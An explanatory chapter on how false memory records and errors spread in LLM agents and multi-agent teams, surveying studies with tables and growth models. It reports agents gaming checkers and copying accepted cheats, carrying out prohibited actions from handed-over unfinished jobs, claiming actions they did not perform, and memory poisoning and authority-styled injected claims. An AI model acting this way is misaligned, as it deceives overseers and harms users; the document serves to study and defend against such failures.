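Records in an agent's memory influence how it carries out a task. The system then stores that run, which influences the next one, so a faulty run can mislead later ones. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which one bad write can affect the agent for many steps afterwards. Agents also improve through this loop, because a correct run can guide the next one.

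MemoryDojo's poisoned records sometimes spread this way, although most poisoned retrievals contained only the original record. The loop can also start when the agent saves one of its own failed runs as a success, without an attacker or a false record.

### Experience-following

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but if that output is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the new run is then stored, later tasks have another faulty example to copy.

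The experiments used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in its memory and worked through at least 1,200 tasks.

The researchers compared four policies for what to store. The automatic check used a language model's judgement, which for the medical agent was only the model's own signal that it had finished the task. The strict check simulated a careful human reviewer by comparing each output with the known answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

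| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that pass the automatic check | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that pass the strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The medical and driving agents did worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing new, while the network agent did about the same. All three did best when they stored only verified runs. The automatic check greatly helped the medical agent, but the driving agent did worse with it than with its original memory.

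A larger memory might harm performance just by returning less suitable examples. To separate this effect from that of copied errors, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. When it stored every run, or every run that passed the automatic check, the gap between its performance with stored paths and with correct ones widened as it completed more tasks. When it stored only verified runs, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with the stored paths than with the correct ones.

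GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may copy less readily. Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the driving test with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same benefit from storing verified runs, but they did not retest the policy of storing everything.

### Why deletion can make things worse

One remedy is to delete records that lead to bad results. In the same study, the system scored every run that used a record and deleted the record if its average score was too low after at least five retrievals. The table shows accuracy before and after adding this rule, with the same check used for storage and deletion.

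| Agent | Strict check | Automatic check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medical records | 38.9 → 42.7 | 31.4 → 32.0 |
| Driving | 50.9 → 51.8 | 37.0 → 34.0 |
| Network attacks | 63.3 → 67.7 | 60.7 → 53.1 |

If the evaluator is weak, the system can delete the wrong records. An evaluator for the invoice agent might count a job as successful whenever the bank confirms a payment. The record of the false discount would score well every time. A correct record with the instruction to stop and query any invoice that doesn't match its order would score badly, because those jobs end without a payment. After enough retrievals, the system would delete the correct record and keep the false one.

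Deleting records that the agent rarely used was safer. It shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. But it leaves in place any false record that the agent uses often.

Models often fail to catch their own mistakes. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), models answered factual questions and graded their answers before storing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%.

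Regrading the answers with a stronger model helped only slightly. Claude's stored grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth, and GPT-5.4's grades had a correlation of 0.32. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. The larger GPT models tracked the truth better than the smallest one, but their errors tended to match Claude's, so they often approved the same false answers.

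A memory with inflated grades can still be better than no memory. In a test of writing database queries, an agent without memory got 52.4% right and one that graded its own memory got 54.0%. Lowering the grades of suspicious records raised accuracy to 56.9%.

### Lessons drawn from bad luck

Even an evaluator that always knows whether a run succeeded can't prevent every false lesson, because a sound decision sometimes fails by chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how such a failure affects the next decision. In each of 256 invented settings, an agent had two tools for the same job, and a log showed that one was clearly more reliable. A scripted run used the more reliable tool and hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then received the lesson, the full log and a note that the previous run had failed, and chose a tool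 for the next run.

Across 11 current models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. This fell to 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, even though the session still had information about the failure. The lesson therefore had an effect beyond that of the information alone.

The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were connected, and 4 points when it included a statement that they were independent. Without that statement, it is partly reasonable to avoid a tool that has just failed. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed a clear effect. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the results ruled out an effect of 10 points or more.

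Better instructions on how to write lessons reduced the problem. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, they chose the worse tool 7.5% of the time. A neutral instruction that also let them say that nothing needed to change lowered this to 3.1%.

The experiment covers only one cycle, in which an agent draws a lesson from a run and uses it to make a decision. Over more cycles, an agent that avoids the better tool would also stop collecting evidence that the tool works, so the lesson might be hard to correct.

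### How an error returns in a new rule

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes the reuse of an old error from "error reproduction", in which the error returns in newly written guidance. For example, a false rule may tell the invoice agent to skip the order check for paper supplies. The agent pays twelve invoices this way and nobody complains. Someone then finds the rule and deletes it. When the system next summarises its experience with paper invoices, it may write the same rule again without reading the old one, because the twelve payments appear to have succeeded without an order check.

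One proposed design stores the raw runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the system retrieves similar runs and may derive guidance from them, such as a strategy based on successes or warnings based on failures. It discards this guidance when the task ends. Errors in the stored runs can still affect later tasks, but not through a stored rule.

The researchers compared this with three other memory designs on text-based household, online shopping and elementary science tasks. They used three open-weight models and ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, they froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows average success after the last round across the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The no-memory figure is the average result for ReAct, a standard agent included for comparison.

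| What the agent keeps | Average success (%) |
|---|---:|
| Raw runs, with derived guidance discarded | 59.9 |
| Raw runs | 53.5 |
| Derived rules | 49.0 |
| Raw runs and derived rules | 49.3 |
| No memory | 40.6 |

Adding rules to the stored runs lowered the average by about four points. But an agent with only stored rules beat the agent without memory in all nine combinations, so the errors in those rules didn't outweigh their benefits.

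The winning design also has the advantage of learning from past results which kind of guidance to use for each task, so Wang and colleagues ran a closer comparison. Both versions derived guidance in the same way, but one stored it for later and the other discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four combinations they tried. The gain was 28 points for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks but only 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which already succeeded more than 90% of the time.

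In another experiment, having GPT-5.5 check each new rule before it was stored raised the rules-only agent's success on the shopping test from 38.7% to 46.0%. However, giving the same approved rules to the agent that normally discards its guidance lowered that agent's success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a rule can pass the check and still be unhelpful for a particular task.

### What the records' ancestry shows

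The paper's appendix traces each rule's ancestry to test more directly whether errors were passing from old rules to new ones, since discarding rules could improve results even if they weren't. A rule's parents are the stored rules that were in the agent's context during the runs the system derived it from. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where the agent retrieved it than on those where it didn't.

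In most of the six settings Wang and colleagues examined, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on the household tasks. Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the parents caused their descendants' problems. An agent might retrieve both a parent and its descendant on hard tasks, making both look harmful when neither is. Many rules also share ancestors and test tasks, so they are not fully independent evidence. Wang and colleagues don't report how many rules were in each group, and they say explicitly that the associations are not causal.

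They also tested the immediate effect of false guidance on 30 tasks in simulated apps. The success rate was 23% with no stored skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with versions that contained a wrong rule. The difference between no skills and wrong skills is about one task, and the test didn't track whether the mistakes reappeared in later rules.

Stored rules can also do harm when they are correct. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model judge traced 52% of these failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of the failures, and in another 32% the agent applied a valid item to the wrong situation, misused it, or followed it when memory held a better one. Stored rules could therefore lower an agent's success rate even if no error were ever written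 into a new rule.

### An illustrative growth model

A simple calculation shows when bad records would multiply. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the agent retrieves a bad record in 10 tasks before the record drops out of use, follows it in a quarter of them, and half of those runs produce a new bad record. The average number of successors is

$$R = n \times a \times w = 10 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 1.25$$

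where $n$ is the number of tasks that retrieve the record, $a$ is the share in which the agent follows it, and $w$ is the share of those runs that yield a new bad record. If every successor behaves in the same way, one bad record leads on average to about nine in the tenth generation. If $R$ is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the line eventually dies out.

| Change | Calculation | Successors per record |
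|---|---|---:|
| None | 10 × 0.25 × 0.5 | 1.25 |
| The record expires after 6 retrievals | 6 × 0.25 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The agent follows it in 15% of tasks | 10 × 0.15 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A check rejects half of the new bad records | 10 × 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.63 |

If only one of the three factors changes, it has to fall by more than a fifth to bring $R$ below 1. Cutting all three by 10% is also enough, and lowers $R$ to 0.91.

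Whether $R$ is above or below 1 could depend on the quality of the evaluator. If the system stored exactly the faulty runs that its own model approved, and each became a new bad record, the approval rates that Asadolahi and colleagues measured could replace the half. $R$ would then be 0.78 with Claude Haiku 4.5's rate, 1.03 with GPT-5.4's and 1.35 with GPT-5.4-mini's. These rates come from factual questions, so they don't predict what would happen to a real invoice agent.

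Even with an average of 1.25 successors per bad record, a particular error can die out. If the ten tasks are independent, a bad record has a 26% chance of leaving no successors. Including the lines that die out later, about 59% disappear without any repair. A single error that fades away is therefore weak evidence that a memory system is safe.

The model also gives the agent the same chance of following a bad record no matter how many other records agree with it. *Experience Rot* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. It tested agents on a tool that had changed since the earlier tasks in their conversation. The agents succeeded at the next task 46% of the time after one outdated task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. When the earlier experience was still valid, they succeeded at least 97% of the time. These examples were in the conversation rather than in long-term memory, but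 several stored records that repeat an error might have a similar effect.

### Why contamination need not keep growing

A growth rate of 1.25 can't continue indefinitely. The agent reads only a few records for each task, so bad records eventually displace each other among the few it retrieves. A task that retrieves ten bad records still produces only one run to store. If the system writes one record per task, the number of bad records can't grow faster than the number of tasks.

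The share of bad records may also settle at a stable level if the system replaces old records. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL* (a different group from MemoryDojo's), analyse a memory with a fixed number of slots. At each update, a correct slot becomes wrong with probability $\gamma$, and a wrong slot becomes correct with probability $\lambda$. The wrong share $x$ stops changing when the two flows are equal:

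$$\gamma(1-x) = \lambda x, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\lambda}$$

If 2% of correct memory slots go wrong at each update ($\gamma$) and 8% of wrong ones get fixed ($\lambda$), the share of wrong slots settles at 20%. If $\gamma$ is only an upper limit on the first rate and $\lambda$ a lower limit on the second, the long-run share is at most 20%.

This calculation treats the two probabilities as constant, but a contaminated memory may cause more mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues include that feedback in their model. The share of wrong records can still settle, but at a higher level than lenient grading alone would produce. If the feedback is strong enough, the share no longer settles and instead rises towards 100%. They estimated that their database agent's error rate would rise by about 38 percentage points if the records it trusted went from all correct to all wrong.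 They report that the steady level predicted by the model matched the share of wrong records in the agent's actual memory.

When a memory never deletes anything, its share of false records can rise or fall. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten records about a made-up fact, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the fact and stored its answer. After the start, any new false records came from the agent's own answers.

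Of 220 runs, 173 ended with more than 51% of the records false, 39 ended with less than 31% false, and only eight fell in between. In each of two runs with Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight records the agent read were false. In one, the agent gave the true answer at the first step, and the share of false records eventually fell to 7%. In the other, it repeated the false answer, and the share rose to 99%.

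If a small share $f$ of the records is false and the agent reads eight records per task, a false record appears in a share of about $8f$ of its tasks, so the false share grows only if the agent copies the falsehood in more than one in eight of those tasks. Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on real facts about capital cities, and it correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

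Early corrections helped more than late ones. When 15 true answers were added at the start, 20% of runs ended with mostly false memories, compared with 33% when the answers were spread evenly, 40% when they were added at the end, and 47% when none were added. A check that admitted only answers agreeing with the majority of records made things worse, leaving every model's memory more than 99% false, because most records were already false.

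These results depend heavily on random retrieval. With embedding search instead, the agent read nearly the same records at every step. Memories that started with 10% false records ended mostly false in 3% of runs, compared with 53% under random retrieval, but those that started with 90% false records ended mostly false in every run.

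## How a fault spreads between agents

A false record can mislead agents that did not write it. Suppose the firm divides its invoice work among four agents: one reads the mail, one pays suppliers, one reconciles the accounts and one writes the monthly report. The mail agent accepts a false claim that the paper supplier has a new bank account.

If the agents share a memory, the mail agent can store the new account details and the payment agent can retrieve them weeks later. If they exchange messages, the mail agent can report the change directly, without any long-term memory. The mail agent can also prepare the payment and hand over the unfinished job, so that the payment agent receives a decision to pay as well as the claim that the account has changed.

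These routes can combine. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that agents forward each other's messages, summarise them and save them to shared memory. A claim that arrives in a message can therefore be stored there as a record.

### How repetition makes a claim look confirmed

Suppose the payment agent logs a transfer to the new account, the reconciliation agent notes that the transfer matches the details on file, and the reporting agent lists the change of account. A manager who doubts the change will find that all three agents agree, but they all took the account number from the mail agent's record, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond that record.

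As a hypothetical example, if each of the three agents checked the account against a separate source and had a 10% chance of error, all three would be wrong 0.1% of the time. If they all copied one record that had a 10% chance of being false, all three would be wrong 10% of the time.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say a group of agents has reached "false consensus" when the share relying on a false claim passes a chosen threshold and stays above it for several rounds. They studied messages within a single job rather than stored memory.

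### A model of spread through messages

Their model follows one false claim through a network of agents:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j \in N(i)}\big(1-\beta s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$, and $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose messages it reads. The parameter $\beta$ is the chance that a message from an agent relying on the claim convinces a reader, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it, and the second covers those that newly adopt it.

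With $\beta = 0.37$, an agent that reads one message repeating the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it. An agent that reads three has a chance of $1 - 0.63^3$, or 75%. The formula assumes each message has an independent chance of convincing the agent, even though all three may come from one source.

For small outbreaks, the model gives a condition for growth:

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

The table $A$ shows which agents read which. Its spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, measures how strongly the connections can multiply a claim from round to round. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents that all read each other, and 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four workers.

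It is zero for a one-way chain because nothing returns to an earlier agent. The condition therefore never predicts growth in a chain, even though a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

To fit the model, the researchers gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. By the end, the codeword had reached 92% of agents in a chain, 98% in a group where everyone read everyone, and 100% in a network with a central agent. The fitted curves were close to the data, but each used two adjustable numbers to match only four points. On logs from more realistic attacks, the average squared error was 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points, so the model describes the general course of an outbreak better than its size.

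### Network shape and apparent authority

In the main test of ordinary errors, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. They ran teams of three or four agents, including some whose job was to review the work, in six widely used frameworks. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, 89% of agents did.

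The shape of the network affected when the error reached each agent. In chains, the error advanced one stage at a time. In networks with a central agent, it spread to the workers once the central agent had adopted it. Where all agents shared one conversation, it reached all of them within about three messages.

How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a central agent, an error that began with that agent always reached the whole team. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. In the invoice firm, the most damaging agent to mislead would be the one that collects the other agents' results and assigns the next job.

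But when the researchers inserted false claims into the same networks as ordinary messages in a separate test, a bare claim rarely reached the final result. The exception was one set of tasks in MetaGPT, where it succeeded 47% of the time. When the claim looked like company policy or an urgent security matter, it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. The connections between agents hadn't changed, so apparent authority must have made most of the difference. Authority may also help explain why the outdated notice spread almost completely, since that notice was part of an agent's instructions.

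Xie and colleagues argue that early agreement on an error makes it harder to correct, because later work builds on it. Their evidence is weak. They counted the rounds of faulty work that had accumulated before a correction, and found 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Faulty work naturally accumulates the longer a correction is delayed, and the test didn't measure whether later corrections were also more likely to fail.

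In the memory experiment by Chen and colleagues, early corrections helped more than late ones. This experiment is better evidence, although it did not involve a team of agents.

### Filtering the messages

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the graph go through. If the graph contradicts a claim, the filter returns the message and the conflicting evidence to the sender for a rewrite.

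Unknown claims are the difficult case. The filter can be set to forward them with a warning, verify only those from influential agents, or verify them all. The table shows averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack.

| Defence | No false claim in the result (%) | Usable result with no false claim (%) | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32 | 32 | 12,700 |
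| Filter, unknown claims forwarded with a warning | 89 | 88 | 21,200 |
| Filter, unknown claims from influential agents verified | 93 | 91 | 30,800 |
| Filter, all unknown claims verified | 94 | 93 | 57,600 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79 | 11 | 19,900 |
| A guard on which agent may act next | 76 | 16 | 13,300 |

The last two defences blocked many false claims, but mostly by stopping the job. The filter usually let the team finish, but it performed below its average in some cases. In LangGraph, when the false claim looked like company policy, the setting that used the fewest resources kept it out of the result only 58% of the time.

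The filter must also be able to block messages. In a test where it could detect false claims but not block them, only 3% of results were clean, about the same as with no defence.

The filter checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, which may have made the task easier than in practice. To catch the supplier's false account number, the filter would need the contract or some other reliable source. Without one, the claim would remain unverified, and the setting that uses the fewest resources would pass it to the payment agent with a warning.

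### Four ways a shared memory fails

A shared memory can reach agents that start work long after the original job has ended. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways shared memory can fail. The researchers tested for each in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them helped build. The examples below come from the invoice firm.

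| Failure | Example | Measurement in MemClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | A marketing agent retrieves bank details meant for the payment team. | Searches returned records to agents outside the permitted group in 72 of 164 attempts. |
| Stale propagation | The mail agent updates an address, but the payment agent still gets the old one. | Agents in the same group found new records in 117 of 120 attempts. |
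| Contradiction persistence | Two bank accounts for one supplier both remain active. | The service retired the older record in all 90 cases where it had stored both. |
| Provenance collapse | Nobody can find out which agent recorded the new account. | The service traced all 50 chains of four records to the right writers. |

The researchers didn't plant any false records, so these figures describe the routes a false record might take. In a separate test of eight facts, a new record was typically available to other agents in under a second. That speed helps corrections, but a false record would presumably be available just as fast.

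Boundaries between groups can limit how far such a record travels. The leakage result is uncertain, since another experiment on the same service produced no leaks in 80 attempts. The researchers also found that an agent with limited access could fetch another group's record if it had the record's identifier. After the operator fixed this, all 36 such attempts failed.

The perfect score for contradictions leaves out many failures. MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 writes as near-duplicates before it could check whether they contradicted anything, and it detected the contradiction in only 49% of all 200 pairs. Some of the rejected writes were real duplicates, because the test had generated repetitive text. But a correction can closely resemble the record it corrects, so if the false account number is stored first, MemClaw may reject the true one.

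The provenance result is also limited. The test program itself linked each record to the one before it, so the result shows that the service preserves such links, but not that agents would supply them. Even a correct link to the mail agent doesn't show whether the email that agent read was genuine.

### Handing over unfinished work

An agent that takes over a job receives its predecessor's reasoning, results and half-completed actions. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether receiving these makes the new agent more likely to do something prohibited. They built 20 scenarios, including refunds, software releases and medical communication. Each gave the agent two tools for inspecting the situation, one harmful action and one safe way to finish.

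A model modified to refuse less started each job. It inspected the situation and prepared the harmful action, and the researchers froze the history before the action ran. They then gave this history to a second agent and told it to continue. For comparison, they also gave the second agent a legitimate version of the task and, separately, the harmful request directly. The table shows how often the second agent carried out the prohibited action, in percent.

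| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

Each scenario ran once per condition, so a single scenario can change the rate by five percentage points. Qwen's small increase therefore means little, but the other increases are much larger. A model's refusal of a harmful request is evidently a poor guide to what it will do when another agent has already begun the work.

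The prepared action seems to have mattered more than the reasoning before it. When the researchers cut the history short, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 5% to 20% of runs, and all six harmful runs came from histories that still contained a complete tool call. DeepSeek caused no harm with shortened histories, but it didn't recover successfully either. Every run ran out of time or left the job unresolved.

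An invoice agent may be even less likely to object, because paying suppliers is part of its job. The experiment used requests that the receiving agent could recognise as prohibited, whereas a prepared payment to a false account looks legitimate.

Wu and colleagues compare this process to an epidemic. An outbreak grows if each affected agent affects more than one other on average, the same threshold as in the growth model for bad records. If 40% of recipients were affected and passed the fault on, each affected agent would need to make more than 2.5 handovers on average for the outbreak to grow. The experiment doesn't show that faults would spread this way, because it used artificially produced work and didn't measure whether the second agent influenced a third.

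Agents can also have connections that nobody intended. In one test, researchers ran two supposedly separate copies of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent in its default Docker setup and transferred data from one to the other over a shared network. They supplied the network address themselves, so the test doesn't show that an agent would find the connection on its own.

### Accepted work as a precedent

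Agents may copy a bad method because a system has accepted it before. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that contained a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. This record worked much like a store of past successes, though the study was about cheating and did not test poisoned memory.

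After seeing an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected did not remove its influence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

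These rates probably overstate what would happen with a false bank account. The cheat let agents pass a test that honest work couldn't pass, whereas a wrong account number doesn't help the payment agent do its task. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An accepted cheat had much less influence on later behavior when it was passed on only through written notes. Agents that had seen one went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents with no such history. A precedent may therefore be more likely to survive in memory if the system stores the example itself rather than just a summary.

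A fault can spread through stored examples, as it did in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to get false mathematical proofs past an automatic checker and saved the method in memory as a breakthrough. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. tbreak reports that the remaining 34 problems were marked as solved within 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but had no way to stop the spread.

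Evidence from outside such experiments is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation that counted roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board used by OpenAI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strong the spread was, because agents were unlikely to find such a board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

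### When extra agents catch errors

Additional agents can also remove mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three models took turns answering questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later model received the question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

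Of the claims followed from one model to the next, 55% became correct or less wrong, 21% remained unsupported and 7% got worse. Another 15% were deleted or were good claims that a later model spoiled. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while the hallucination score improved.

Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 apparently always answered first, and Llama 3 70B, which had the lowest hallucination score, answered last in chains of three. When the researchers varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, while GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it answered first. This rough comparison attributes a little over half of the drop in score to seeing the earlier answers. The paper also announces tests with planted errors and longer chains but gives no results for them.

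The models in this study could compare an earlier answer with what they had learned in training, but the agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments had little reason to doubt a notice about a project's data source. Adding a reviewer didn't reliably help them. Outside evidence may help more than another model's opinion. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, a method that retrieved documents before answering had an accuracy of roughly 0.8, higher than the three-model chain, but a worse hallucination score.

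A warning can limit the spread of cheating if it comes early enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One honest warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

In the invoice firm, a fifth agent that checked payments only against the shared memory would do no better than an agent checking its own work.

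## Why the system still appears to work

An agent with a false record in its memory can pay most invoices correctly, explain each payment clearly and set off no alarms. This is silent degradation, a fall in correctness or safety that the system's own monitoring doesn't detect. It has several possible causes, which often occur together.

### Most tasks never touch the record

A false bank account for the paper supplier affects only payments to that supplier. If the company has fifty suppliers, a manager who checks a few payments at random will probably find nothing wrong.

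Random checks would often have missed the attack in MemoryDojo too. In the runs where Memora started with a long history, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in about 5% of later tasks, so someone who reviewed ten of those tasks at random would have a 58% chance of seeing no harm.

Security tests that cover only one session can miss the problem. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), leading agents were vulnerable to delayed attacks even when they resisted most attacks within a single interaction.

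Tests that start with a clean memory also miss the effects of poisoning. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents got 91% to 97% of tasks right with no poison in memory, but 55% to 67% of their responses shifted towards what the attacker wanted when poison was present. A company that tests its agent with a fresh memory therefore learns little about how the agent behaves when staff use it.

### The requested work still gets done

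An agent can complete the requested task while also taking an unwanted action. If the invoice agent copies a stranger in on an email, the client still receives the invoice. The travel assistant in Unit 42's demonstration made the booking the user wanted but also sent the booking details to an outside server.

MemoryDojo checks separately whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues report the results as separate rates, but in one case the rates imply that the agent did both in some tasks. With Memora, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and refined poisons, the percentages work out to 802 tasks in which the agent failed the user 226 times and carried out the attacker's goal 275 times. Even if all 226 failures were among those 275 tasks, the agent did both in the other 49.

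### Tests that check only the result

Suppose a false rule leads the invoice agent to skip the manager's approval for a payment that the manager would have approved anyway. The right supplier still gets the right amount, so a test that compares the final accounts with the expected ones will pass. The test will also pass after any change in the order of tool calls that leaves the final accounts correct.

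In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how much such tests can miss. They used τ-bench, in which agents handle customer service for an airline and a retailer. GPT-5 read the complete record of each run and checked whether the agent followed company policy, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done and respected the customer's wishes. Among the runs the benchmark counted as successes, about 27% of GPT-5's own and up to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's contained at least one violation. The researchers reviewed 131 of these cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 in about 95% of them.

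These percentages count minor and serious violations alike. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on a newer version of the same benchmark. In most of one group of violations it found, the agent had written to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade. That seems harmless compared with skipping an approval. Neither study involved poisoned memory, so they show what kinds of violations a test of results can miss, but not how often a false record causes them.

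### Explanations that rest on the false record

If the manager asks why a payment went to a new account, the agent can answer that the supplier changed banks in May. This explanation is coherent and may accurately describe how the agent decided, but it doesn't help the manager because the supplier never changed banks.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives an example. A user has 20 Spotify playlists, but someone has planted a record of a conversation in which the assistant says there are 15. If the user asks again, the agent can answer 15 and cite that conversation as its source. The planted record has the same form as a real one, including a date, so nothing in its wording shows that it is fake.

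The agent's explanation of its answer may also leave out the poisoned record. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the false content isn't in the user's later question, so someone who reads only the question and the answer can't tell where the error came from. The agent's intermediate reasoning might help, but the paper warns that it can be unreliable and is more useful in some models than others.

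### What ordinary alarms measure

Companies usually monitor software for error messages, slow responses and outages, and may also track what each job costs. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) notes that standard measures show whether a response arrived, but not whether it was right. A payment to a stranger's account needs the same tool calls as a payment to the supplier and takes about as long. A false rule that removes the order check would even make the agent look faster and cheaper.

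Bajaj collected 36 publicly documented failures and classified 19 as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, which makes sense because a server that runs out of memory produces an error.

The overall 53% figure is only a rough guide. The incidents come largely from court documents, regulators and the press, so they are unusually serious. Bajaj also defines AI failure broadly enough to include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, and decided alone which incidents were silent.

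### How well performance holds up

MemoryDojo partly supports the idea that a poisoned agent does its ordinary work as well as before. In the trajectories that began with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the researchers measured the share of tasks that the agent completed. After the last task, they also made a request that drew on the earlier conversations, such as asking for a documentary that should reflect the user's tastes. They compared the results with runs that had no poison.

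| Memory system | Tasks completed, with poison (%) | Recall questions correct, with poison (%) | Recall compared with clean runs |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A-MEM | 79.2 | 76.9 | Lower |
| Graphiti | 82.7 | 70.2 | Lower |
| Letta | 70.5 | 65.2 | No significant change |
| Mem0 | 77.8 | 64.4 | Lower |
| Memora | 77.7 | 75.0 | No significant change |

The main text of the paper describes task success as "largely preserved", and the appendix adds that it was slightly lower on average. On recall, however, three of the five systems got worse at answering questions about harmless conversations unrelated to the attack. The paper shows the clean results only in charts, so the table gives the direction of the change but not its size. The researchers used only 31 different questions, repeating them for each of the four attacker goals.

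The attacks had little chance to lower task success in these runs, because the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at most about 5% of later tasks. The results differ in the single-domain runs, where attacks worked more often. Each cell in the table shows the percentage with the ordinary poison, then with the refined one, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model.

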